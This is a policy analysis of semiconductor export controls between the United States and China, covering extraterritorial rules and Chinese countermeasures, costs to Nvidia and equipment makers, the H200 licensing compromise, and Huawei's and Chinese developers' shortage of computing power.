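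China's domestic laws are more of a threat to companies. Under rules from January 2021, a Chinese company must tell the commerce ministry within 30 days if a foreign law wrongly stops it from trading with a third country. The ministry can then order people in China not to comply with that law, and a company that loses money because someone complied anyway can sue. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 goes further by forbidding organizations and individuals to carry out foreign governments' "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens and companies, and it lets the victims sue in Chinese courts.

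The State Council, China's cabinet, added regulations on April 7, 2026. They allow countermeasures when a foreign state's "unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction" violates international law and harms China's sovereignty, security or development interests, according to People's Daily Online. China decides what counts as unlawful, so a foreign company's liability is at least as hard to predict under these regulations as under the EAR.

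In October 2025, ten days after the affiliates rule took effect, China copied BIS's methods in its own controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and chipmaking machines.

| | US rules | China's October 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic content that brings a foreign-made item under the law | More than 25 percent of the price for most destinations, and any amount for some items | 0.1 percent of the value, for magnets and certain other goods |
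| Foreign goods made with domestic technology | Advanced chips and other listed goods | Rare-earth goods made with Chinese mining, refining or magnet technology |
| Companies that listed firms own | Covered from 50 percent ownership (suspended) | Covered from 50 percent ownership (suspended) |

A Japanese factory that made $10,000 worth of magnets with $10 worth of controlled Chinese dysprosium, a rare earth, would have needed China's permission to sell them to a customer in Germany. China also planned to decide case by case whether to permit sales of rare earths for making advanced chips.

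The parts of China's rare-earth rules on foreign-made goods were due to start on December 1, 2025. They never took effect because China suspended the rules on November 7, in the same truce that led BIS to suspend the affiliates rule. The suspension originally ran until November 10, 2026. China's later two-month extension for 16 American organizations concerned a separate measure, so it doesn't settle the status of the rare-earth rules. The truce left in place the 2021 laws and the licenses that China has required since April 2025 for exports of seven rare earths.

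China's rare-earth rules won more concessions from the US government in three weeks than its WTO case had in three years. They worked because American manufacturers need the metals. The foreign direct product rule works on chip factories for a similar reason, since they need American technology.

### Companies caught in between

ASML could soon face a conflict between American and Chinese law. Suppose it has a contract to maintain a DUV machine at an advanced factory in Shanghai, and Congress passes the MATCH Act with the June version's license requirement for servicing. If BIS refused the license, ASML would break American law by sending an engineer, though Dutch law might allow the work. If ASML canceled the contract, it would risk heavy penalties under the decrees China adopted in 2026 against companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

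ASML would probably obey Washington, because it needs American parts to build its machines. Estimates of the service revenue at stake usually range from $1 billion to $1.5 billion, but IO+ reports that up to $9 billion in total Chinese sales could be at risk. Boero (2026) reports in *Le géant européen ASML s'oppose au MATCH Act* that ASML publicly opposes the MATCH Act and fears knock-on effects across the chip industry. A Dutch ban on servicing would spare ASML from choosing between its own government's policy and America's, though China could still retaliate.

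The Dutch company Nexperia makes simple chips for cars. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, is on the Entity List, so the affiliates rule of September 29, 2025, extended to Nexperia too. The next day, the Dutch government gave itself the power to block the company's major decisions, citing bad management. China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations on October 4, and carmakers soon warned of shortages.

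### Would the controls work without this reach?

Supporters of the MATCH Act, including the Washington advocacy group FDD Action in its *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), say that controls on American companies alone leave allies free to supply China. The Vandenberg Coalition's *PRIMER* (2026) makes a weaker version of this argument, claiming that US controls don't stop allies from buying American tools and reselling them to China. But the EAR covers reexports, so the controls do stop this. The gap is in tools that allies make themselves.

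That gap has been large. After losing access to EUV machines, Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, IO+ reports, and more than 300 may now be running. Chinese engineers have used this older equipment to make advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend AI chips, by exposing each wafer several times, though the process is expensive and wastes more chips. The reach of US rules also mattered in 2020, when BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to Huawei's suppliers and Taiwan's TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. A rule limited to American factories could not have achieved this.

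ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own machines faster, according to Stanciuc. Chinese factories might also take apart and copy the machines they have if nobody will maintain them. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, thinks China "likely won't be able to" make its own chips without these tools "for years to come", as quoted in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). He and Dassen could both be right, since a ban can slow Chinese chipmaking for several years and still leave ASML with a strong Chinese competitor afterward. ASML has a large financial stake in the argument, since China provides between a fifth and a third of its revenue, depending on the report.

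Critics of the controls warn that countries will also replace American technology to escape American rules. There is less evidence for this, and much of it comes from Malaysia. According to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*, the Malaysian government was considering Huawei's Ascend 910C chips for the project in September 2026. Choosing them would have made it the first foreign government known to pick Chinese AI chips over American ones, according to the same report. That month, Malaysia's communications minister also welcomed Huawei's plan to train 30,000 Malaysians in AI (Xinhua's *China-Malaysia partnership keeps AI goals on track, says official* (2026)).

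The export controls probably don't explain all of this. Malaysia was considering Huawei's chips two months before the November rule, wanted more control over its data, and described the choice as purely commercial. Huawei was also competing to build a data center for Egypt's government while the Trump administration worked on a rival bid (Сизов, 2026, *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*). By contrast, G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, said in 2023 that it would phase out Chinese hardware to protect its access to American technology, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it the following year.

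Malaysia has hedged by planning two separate national AI systems, one with Chinese technology and one with American, according to Bloomberg's *Malaysia said to grant US request on AI project to counter China* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio had called Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim in late October to ask for an American role, and the United States offered $50 million toward the American system. An IBM-led group that includes Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business would build that system, and US chip restrictions would not affect it, Bloomberg reported. Malaysian officials weren't happy about the request and still have to decide which system will hold the government's secrets.

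## What have the controls cost American firms?

The controls have cost Nvidia billions of dollars in sales, but there is little sign that they have left it short of money for research. Some other American companies have probably lost more relative to their size, though the evidence about them is older and more limited.

Critics of the controls argue that lost sales in China leave American companies with less to spend on research, which will weaken their products and eventually cause the United States to lose its lead. Chipmakers might be especially exposed, according to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, because they spend a great deal designing a new chip before anyone buys one. ITIF (2023) argues that a company with a bigger market can charge less and still have more left over for its next design. If Chinese companies take over the Chinese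 market, they get that advantage instead.

### When BIS lists a customer

The most careful study of the losses is *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It covers American suppliers whose Chinese customers BIS had put on the Entity List, on its list of military users, or on its list of companies it couldn't verify.

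The economists first looked at share prices in 250 cases between 2010 and 2022 in which a listing affected one of 156 American suppliers. For each case, they estimated how the supplier's shares would normally have moved, given the rest of the market, and compared that with how they actually moved from ten days before the announcement to 20 days after. On average, the shares ended up 2.5 percent lower than expected, which cost the average supplier $857 million in market value. Multiplying by 156 gives the study's total of about $130 billion. This total is a drop in what investors thought the companies were worth, added up over many years of listings, and doesn't measure lost sales.

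The economists also compared affected suppliers with companies of similar size in the same industries that exported to China but had no listed customers. They followed both groups from three years before a listing to three years after.

| Measure | Change for affected suppliers |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 8.6 percent lower |
| Employees | 6.6 percent fewer |
| Operating profit | Lower by a quarter of its usual level |
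| Capital spending | No significant change |
| Bank lending | Smaller term loans, higher interest margins, shorter terms |
| Number of American customers | No significant change |

The suppliers didn't find new customers at home or in friendly countries such as Japan and South Korea to replace the ones they lost. Their rate of ending relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed also rose by 50 to 75 percent, and they started about 60 to 68 percent fewer new relationships in China. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that the suppliers feared these customers would resell to listed companies or be listed themselves. If so, uncertainty about the rules caused part of the cost, and clearer rules could have reduced it.

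The study is good evidence that export controls hurt American suppliers. It is weaker evidence about controls on AI chips, because it measures what happened when BIS listed particular customers, and nearly all of those listings came before the October 2022 chip rule. It also doesn't measure research spending, so it can't show whether lost sales reduced research. The unchanged capital spending suggests that companies cut staff before they cut long-term investment. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* also says that suppliers failed to find new buyers, but it relies on this study, so it isn't independent evidence.

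### A model of losing the whole Chinese market

A much larger forecast comes from ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025), which models what would happen if American chipmakers lost some or all of their sales to China. ITIF starts from 2024, when American companies sold about $77 billion worth of chips there. It then assumes that they would go on spending 17.7 percent of their revenue on research:

lost research spending = lost sales × 0.177

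| Share of Chinese sales lost | Lost sales in the first year | Lost research spending |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $7.7 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 25 percent | $19.2 billion | $3.4 billion |
| 50 percent | $38.4 billion | $6.8 billion |
| All | $76.7 billion | $13.6 billion |

Losing all of these sales would also mean over 80,000 fewer jobs in the industry. After five years, American companies would have about 38 percent of the world market instead of 48 percent.

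ITIF calls the complete break hypothetical, and it goes far beyond current policy. Only about a third of the $77 billion comes from logic chips, the category that includes most AI processors. Much of the rest comes from memory, sensors and other ordinary chips that American companies can mostly still sell to China. The 10 and 25 percent cases are closer to what the government has done. However, the 2024 baseline predates much of the AI boom, so it probably understates what American companies could now earn in China from AI chips alone.

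ITIF also assumes that the United States doesn't apply the foreign direct product rule, so in its estimate South Korean, European and Taiwanese companies win most of the business that American firms lose. The United States does apply that rule to AI chips, which makes it harder for foreign companies to replace American suppliers.

The assumption about research spending matters most. ITIF calls it conservative because it thinks companies would normally cut research by more than their revenue fell. But in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023, Nvidia raised its research spending by 39 percent even though its revenue barely grew.

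### Nvidia's sales to China

Nvidia's sales to China, including Hong Kong, more than doubled in the first years of the controls, according to its annual reports. The fiscal years below end in January.

| Fiscal year | Total revenue | Sales to China | China's share | Research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $26.9 billion | $7.1 billion | 26 percent | $5.3 billion |
| 2023 | $27.0 billion | $5.8 billion | 21 percent | $7.3 billion |
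| 2024 | $60.9 billion | $10.3 billion | 17 percent | $8.7 billion |
| 2025 | $130.5 billion | $17.1 billion | 13 percent | $12.9 billion |

China's share of revenue halved because sales elsewhere grew so fast. If China had still accounted for 26 percent of revenue in fiscal 2025, sales there would have been about $34 billion, $17 billion more than they were. That is a high estimate of the loss, because China's share would probably have fallen anyway once American cloud companies started buying AI chips on a huge scale.

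The clearest single loss came from the April 2025 license requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, about a tenth of its revenue that quarter, for H20s and parts it could no longer use. It also said it had been unable to ship $2.5 billion worth of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales in the next. Adding the charge to the lost sales, as people sometimes do, counts some of the loss twice, because Nvidia would have had to pay for making the chips even if it had sold them.

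AMD, a smaller American chip designer, took a charge of about $800 million on the MI308, its own chip for China. That was also about a tenth of its quarterly revenue, so the sudden change cost both companies about the same relative to their size.

The US government allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, and in August it agreed to license them in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Nvidia still sold very few of the chips, partly because Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying them, so the controls caused only some of the sales Nvidia lost after that summer.

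### Did Nvidia spend less on research?

Nvidia has kept raising its spending. It reported operating expenses of $9.2 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, up 57 percent from a year earlier, while revenue more than doubled to $115.8 billion. Research made up about four-fifths of operating expenses a year before. At the same proportion, it would have come to roughly $7.4 billion in the latest quarter, more than Nvidia spent on research in all of fiscal 2023.

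In the same three months, Nvidia paid its shareholders $28.1 billion through dividends and share buybacks. That is about twice the research spending that ITIF estimates the whole American chip industry would lose in a year if it lost all its sales to China. Nvidia can pay for any research it wants to do, and a shortage of good engineers is more likely to limit that research than a lack of money.

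Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter is an even better test, because it assumes no sales of data center processors to China. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's securities filing, Nvidia expects about $130 billion in revenue and $11 billion in operating expenses. Even allowing for the quarter's extra week, average weekly operating expenses would rise by about 11 percent.

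Nvidia's products don't seem to have suffered either. Its new Vera Rubin system brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). The largest cloud companies deployed it in about a month, half the time they had needed for the previous generation, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). Nobody knows how good the chips would have been if Nvidia had also had the Chinese market to itself. But if the controls had weakened its chips, there should be something Nvidia cut or delayed for lack of money, and these results don't contain an obvious example.

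Leadership also depends on what competitors do. In CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a defender of the controls answers Marco Macchiavelli, who co-wrote the New York Fed study. The defender accepts that controls cost American companies sales, but says that their position relative to foreign competitors matters more. The controls therefore have to stop foreign companies from taking those sales, which they have not always done. Crosignani and colleagues found that non-American suppliers of listed Chinese companies increased their revenue after the listings, with stronger results for suppliers in countries allied with the United States.

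### Why a sold-out company loses less

Nvidia could lose the Chinese market and keep growing partly because other customers wanted its chips. Suppose a company can get only 1,000 chips made this quarter and sells them for $30,000 each. American customers want 1,200 and Chinese customers want 200. If the government closes the Chinese market, the company still sells 1,000 chips for $30 million. It loses only the extra that Chinese customers might have paid to get their chips first.

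Now suppose the American customers want only 800. With the Chinese market closed, the company either can't sell the other 200 chips or chooses not to make them, and it loses $6 million in revenue. At a gross margin of 75 percent, about the same as Nvidia's, it would have $4.5 million less for research, other expenses or profit.

Nvidia looks more like the first company. In the latest quarter it increased its commitments to buy parts and manufacturing from $279 billion to $390 billion, and Kerravala reports that it raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from 70 to about 75 percent. A company with many unsold chips would be unlikely to order so many more, though this doesn't prove that Nvidia was turning customers away.

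The H20 was different because Nvidia had designed it for China. Customers elsewhere could buy better chips, so a shortage of H100s didn't create much demand for H20s. Nvidia did sell about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China in the summer of 2025, which let it recover $180 million of the charge.

The chip shortage is also temporary. Suppliers can build more factories over several years, and they would have had more reason to if the Chinese market had been open. If American spending on AI slumped, Nvidia would have chips to spare, and the loss of its Chinese customers would reduce its sales much more.

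### Companies that make chipmaking equipment

American equipment makers depend on China more than Nvidia does. China accounted for 37 percent of Applied Materials' sales in fiscal 2024 and 42 percent of Lam Research's. Equipment makers also can't redirect their products to other buyers as easily. A cloud company can always fit in a few more AI chips, but a chipmaker buys an etching machine only when it has a factory to put it in.

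Lam forecast that the October 2022 rule would cost it $2 billion to $2.5 billion in sales in 2023, and Applied Materials expected to lose up to $2.5 billion. But the rules still allowed most sales of equipment for making older kinds of chips, and Chinese factories then bought so much of it that China's share of Applied Materials' sales rose from 27 percent in fiscal 2023 to 37 percent in fiscal 2024. The company's research spending also rose, from about $2.8 billion in fiscal 2022 to $3.2 billion in fiscal 2024.

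These figures probably understate what the controls cost the companies. Some Chinese factories were stocking up in case the rules got tighter, so part of those sales replaced sales in later years. Without the controls, the companies might also have sold advanced machines in addition to the older ones.

Later rules threatened smaller losses. When BIS introduced the affiliates rule, since suspended, Applied Materials estimated that it would lose $600 million in sales over the next fiscal year, or about 2 percent of its revenue.

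The cost argument is stronger for chipmaking equipment than for AI chips, at least where Japanese or Dutch companies can sell a similar machine. The American company then loses the sale and the Chinese factory gets its machine anyway. But even ITIF (2025), which argues that chip controls are speeding up China's progress, praises the Biden administration for getting Japan and the Netherlands to restrict the most advanced equipment too. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* adds that replacing foreign equipment was already official Chinese policy before the United States started tightening its controls in April 2018. American companies would therefore probably have lost some of this business eventually even without the controls.

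### The H200 compromise

The Trump administration responded to the cost argument by letting Nvidia sell China the H200, a good chip but not its best. *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), dates the decision to December 8, 2025, when President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the chip. The decision followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia at the time. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

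The January 2026 rule turned this into a licensing policy. Besides the performance limits, the testing in the United States and the promise that American customers will suffer no delay, sellers have to meet several conditions:

- They must confirm that the chips are not for military users or weapons programs, and that no such user will get remote access.
- They must describe how the buyer will protect the chips and screen its own customers.
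- They must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
- If the buyer rents out the chips, it may not pass on models trained on them to anyone the license application didn't name, unless BIS agrees.

The 50 percent cap on volume is looser than it sounds. BIS compares sales to China with everything American customers have bought since the chip went on sale, so the H200's total includes purchases from before the rule existed. But that total will stop growing as Americans switch to newer chips, so the cap will limit sales more if Chinese demand lasts.

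The government's 25 percent share isn't in the rule. The government collected it as a tariff when the chips passed through the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the chips took that route.

On a $30,000 chip, the 25 percent payment comes to $7,500. If Nvidia paid it and earned its usual margin before the payment, its gross profit on the chip would fall from $22,500 to $15,000. A sold-out company would rather sell that chip to an American customer. The payment and the promise about delays therefore both give Nvidia a reason to sell China only chips that it can't easily sell at home. Only those sales help the company much, since the others would mostly replace sales to Americans.

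### What Nvidia sold, and why it stopped

In mid-July 2026, six months after the rule took effect, Kessler said that Nvidia had started to deliver H200s but only in very limited numbers, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). In the quarter that ended in October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips and related products to China, about 2 percent of its revenue.

"We are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China," Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said on November 17. She had also been interim chief executive since Huang resigned five days earlier. The Hopper family of chips includes the H200. Kress didn't say why Nvidia had stopped or whether it would start again, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

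Nvidia may have stopped selling AI chips to China for several reasons. BIS had just announced its new rule on remote access, and the government had confirmed its investigation of Megaspeed. Nvidia also set up its board committee on export controls that day. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes the committee's chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". Nvidia gave up these sales while it still had permission to make them, so they are not a direct cost of the licensing rule.

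The compromise annoyed people on both sides. Technopolis News reports that it infuriated those who wanted to deny Chinese labs computing power. They could fairly object that giving the US Treasury 25 percent of the price does not make a chip in a Chinese lab any safer. Huang, who wanted to sell more freely, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country".

The critics who wanted to block the sales have the better case on these numbers. At $25,000 to $31,000 a chip, the range in Epoch AI's smuggling cases, $2.4 billion would buy about 77,000 to 96,000 H200s. Those chips would have at least a third of the computing power of all the H20s that China had legally imported before April 2025. If Nvidia spent its usual share of revenue on research, the same sales would pay for about $150 million of it, compared with the roughly $7.4 billion the company was probably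 already spending each quarter. A few months of deliveries were also unlikely to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips, which was the best argument for selling.

### What the rules cost smaller companies

Smaller companies have the most plausible complaint about paperwork, but almost nobody has measured what it costs them. A $2 million-a-year compliance office would take 2 percent of revenue at a company with $100 million in sales, while Nvidia earns $2 million in about two and a half minutes.

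The Bureau of Industry and Security's own estimates don't help much in measuring the cost. In its January 2026 rule, the bureau predicted that 100 more applications a year would add 28.3 hours of work, or 17 minutes per application. That is too little time for an applicant to properly compile its American sales, describe the buyer's security and list the buyer's remote users. The estimate also leaves out the testing laboratory's fees.

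The evidence is missing partly because of how BIS makes rules. Agencies normally have to analyze what a proposed rule would cost small businesses. BIS can issue export rules without proposing them first, so it doesn't have to do this analysis, and it didn't do one for the January rule.

The New York Fed study provides little evidence about revenue and jobs at small suppliers, because those figures come from companies with published accounts, and the affected suppliers were mostly larger than average. Its findings on bank loans still give small suppliers some reason to worry. Higher interest would barely affect Nvidia, but a small company that has just lost its main Chinese customer may need a loan to keep its engineers.

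## Have Chinese rivals gained more than they lost?

Chinese AI developers have probably lost more from the controls than Chinese chipmakers have gained. The controls keep most of Nvidia's best chips out of China, which gives Huawei and its peers more customers. But Chinese chipmakers can't yet make enough chips for them, so developers such as DeepSeek are short of computing power. The balance could shift in the 2030s, and someone who cares mainly about company profits would already judge it differently.

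### Chinese chipmakers' share of the market

Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Huawei shipped 572,000, up from somewhat more than 300,000. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, had 7 percent of the market, Cambricon 5 percent, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4 percent and Hygon 3 percent.

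These shares count chips, which can differ greatly in computing power. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out that IDC doesn't say which products make up Nvidia's 34 percent or whether they include top models like the B200. The number is puzzling because Nvidia had sold very few H20s since the summer of 2025 and had delivered only a few H200s by mid-July 2026. Some of the 678,000 chips may have been smuggled, and others may be weaker models that need no license. Together they would have less than a third of the computing power of Huawei's chips if they were all H20s, and about five times the power of Huawei's if they were all B200s.

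Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, puts Chinese suppliers' combined share above half but says developers still mostly use Nvidia chips to train the most advanced models.

### Why Huawei can't fill the gap

Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia in 2026, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* The full report from Epoch AI gives these figures:

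| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips in 2026 (estimate) | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of the 2026 chips, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| TPP of a leading chip | 8,000 (Ascend 950) | 54,000 (B300) |

Huawei's Ascend 950 has about half the computing speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, but it compares better on memory. The 950DT, the version with faster memory, has half the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's B300, and Epoch AI assumes that it costs about $20,000, half as much as a B300. The two could therefore offer similar value for work limited by memory speed, such as generating a model's answers. Huawei also makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them together. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's rack, though bigger systems use more power and depend more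 on good software.

The most immediate limit on Huawei's AI chip output is the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls on it took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year, about 510,000 use stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM, 750,000 use slower memory, and 240,000 use Chinese HBM. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output would stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

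Manufacturing is the other limit. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the Taiwanese process Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

Epoch AI had to guess at some of these figures, especially the amount of smuggled memory, but even at the extremes of its ranges, Huawei's output reaches only 6 percent of Nvidia's in 2026.

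American policy therefore both helps and hurts Huawei. The limits on Nvidia's sales give Huawei customers, while the controls on equipment and memory prevent it from supplying them all. According to TechNode (2026), DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, but the schedule depends on how many Huawei can make. That is half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce this year. Because Huawei can't meet demand, it wouldn't sell many fewer chips if Nvidia came back, at least at first, though it might have to charge less.

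### What Huawei gains in software

The closed market may help Huawei more with software. Developers have spent years building on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and have found Huawei's equivalent, CANN, much harder to use. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they never completed a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

On September 30, 2026, DeepSeek released versions of several of its programming tools for Huawei's Ascend chips. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe this as a trade in which Huawei gets a leading lab's help improving its software and DeepSeek gets chips. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, or even 2027. DeepSeek would have had much less reason to do this work if it could have bought all the Nvidia chips it wanted.

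Huawei's chips can already train large models. The company did all the initial training of a 505-billion-parameter model on its older Ascend 910B chips, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026). OODA Loop's *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in major leap for China’s AI self-reliance* reports that another team that included Huawei used the 910C to refine DeepSeek's V4-Pro after its initial training. Still, in an earlier analysis, Epoch AI expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for several years, and to accept the extra cost of Chinese chips when they couldn't get Western ones.

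### Beijing's own limits on Nvidia chips

China wanted to replace foreign chips long before the October 2022 rule. The government set up a national investment fund for chipmakers in 2014. Its Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, aimed for 70 percent domestic content in core components and materials by 2025. Huawei first released CANN in 2018, a year before BIS put the company on the Entity List.

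So the controls can't have caused the policy, but they may have made it work better. Until the controls began, Chinese companies had kept buying heavily from Nvidia, because a company that could buy the best chips had little commercial reason to help Huawei improve its own.

Beijing has since restricted purchases even when Washington allowed them. In July 2026, Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s, but each had to say how many it wanted and why. *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the total might stay below 200,000. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) reports that this was less than half of what the companies had requested. Analysts told the *South China Morning Post* that Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without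 giving up on self-sufficiency (Feng, 2026, *Game-changer?*).

ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200 deliveries in August. Each company's American license apparently allowed up to 100,000 chips, but Beijing required most of them to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. In November, CNews reported in *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of H200s were sitting unused in Hong Kong because Beijing wouldn't let them in. That number seems too high, since Nvidia's licensed sales to China from August to October would amount to fewer than 100,000 chips.

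When Beijing blocks H200 imports, it protects Huawei but leaves DeepSeek and ByteDance with fewer chips, much as the American controls do. Neither critics nor supporters of those controls can attribute that part of the shortage to Washington.

### How short of computing power are Chinese developers?

One of China's largest AI data centers, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Cottier and Bye (2026) in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*.

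They counted and measured the buildings' cooling units in satellite images, since how much heat a building can remove shows roughly how much power its computers draw. They found room for 286 megawatts of computing equipment in four buildings, three of them already running. They then used Huawei's sales at the time each building opened to work out which chips were probably inside, which gave about 113,000 Ascend chips, equal to 81,000 H100s.

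The 90 percent range is 36,000 to 141,000, or about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. At the central estimate, Colossus 2 has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s, more than all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 combined.

China has plenty of buildings and electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data center capacity in China, compared with 56 in the United States by the end of 2026. That is over 40 percent of the American total for data centers of all kinds, so the much larger gap at the biggest AI sites comes mainly from chips.

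Comparing two sites still makes Chinese developers look worse off than they are, because they can split their work between several data centers and also use smuggled chips and chips rented abroad.

But the developers complain of a chip shortage. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the embargo on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. In December 2026, Jing Yang, the Asia bureau chief of The Information, said DeepSeek and Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, had more money than computing power to spend it on (Leong (2026), in *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*). The companies' requests for H200s are better evidence than these remarks because the companies were offering to pay. If Beijing's quota was close to 200,000, they had asked for more than 400,000, which would cost about $12 billion at $30,000 each.

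### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese models seem much closer to American ones than the gap in computing power would suggest. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party say the common assumption in Washington that Chinese models are about six months behind "no longer holds" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity.

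Their main example is a model from Zhipu, a Chinese company on the Entity List. An American developer reported in September 2026 that the model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That gap is barely shorter than six months, so the example supports the old assumption about as well as it refutes it. The more important difference is that Zhipu published its model's weights, so anyone can download them and remove the safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

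China's best models can be nearly as good as America's even if China has far fewer chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models that year but argued that America's larger stock of chips would still matter a great deal for the economy and for technological leadership. Training a good model takes chips, and running it for millions of users or having thousands of copies do research takes many more. One lab could therefore run ten times as many copies as another with an equally good model.

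Chinese developers also save computing power by training their models on answers from American ones. The House committees say that Chinese developers used fake accounts to collect huge numbers of these answers, and they attribute much of China's "apparent progress" to this practice. The committees were making a case against Chinese models, so they had reason to stress copying over good engineering, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each contributed.

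### Did scarcity make Chinese developers more efficient?

Critics of the controls argue that Chinese labs learned to do more with fewer chips because of the shortage. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, by Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, connects the changing supply of chips with more efficient training, cheaper use and the boom in open models. DeepSeek, for example, wrote software to work around the slow links between its H800s.

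DeepSeek's low prices are often cited as proof that Chinese rivals have gained, but a low price can also mean a low profit margin or a subsidy. In April 2026 DeepSeek charged $3.48 for a million tokens (word fragments) of output from V4-Pro, while OpenAI charged $30 and Anthropic $25 for their models, according to Fortune (2026). The House committees say that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and receiving state funds and subsidized computing. Fortune also reports that other Chinese developers had raised prices and dropped unlimited subscriptions, as American companies had done to manage demand.

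Scarcity probably did produce some efficiency. For Chinese labs to come out ahead, though, it would have to produce enough to make up for the missing chips:

useful computing power = number of chips × useful work per chip

If the controls leave a lab with a quarter of the chips it would otherwise have, the lab has to be four times as efficient as it would otherwise be to break even. It would have made some efficiency gains without the controls, since American labs also want to cut their costs. Testing new ideas takes chips too, so a shortage can slow the search for better methods. DeepSeek also publishes many of its methods, so an American lab can use them on more and better chips.

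### Running DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips

On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips and said the system was already handling substantial customer traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports the company's figures for a two-hour period. Requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, the length of a book. Half got the start of an answer within 277 milliseconds, and the model then wrote about 138 tokens a second for each user.

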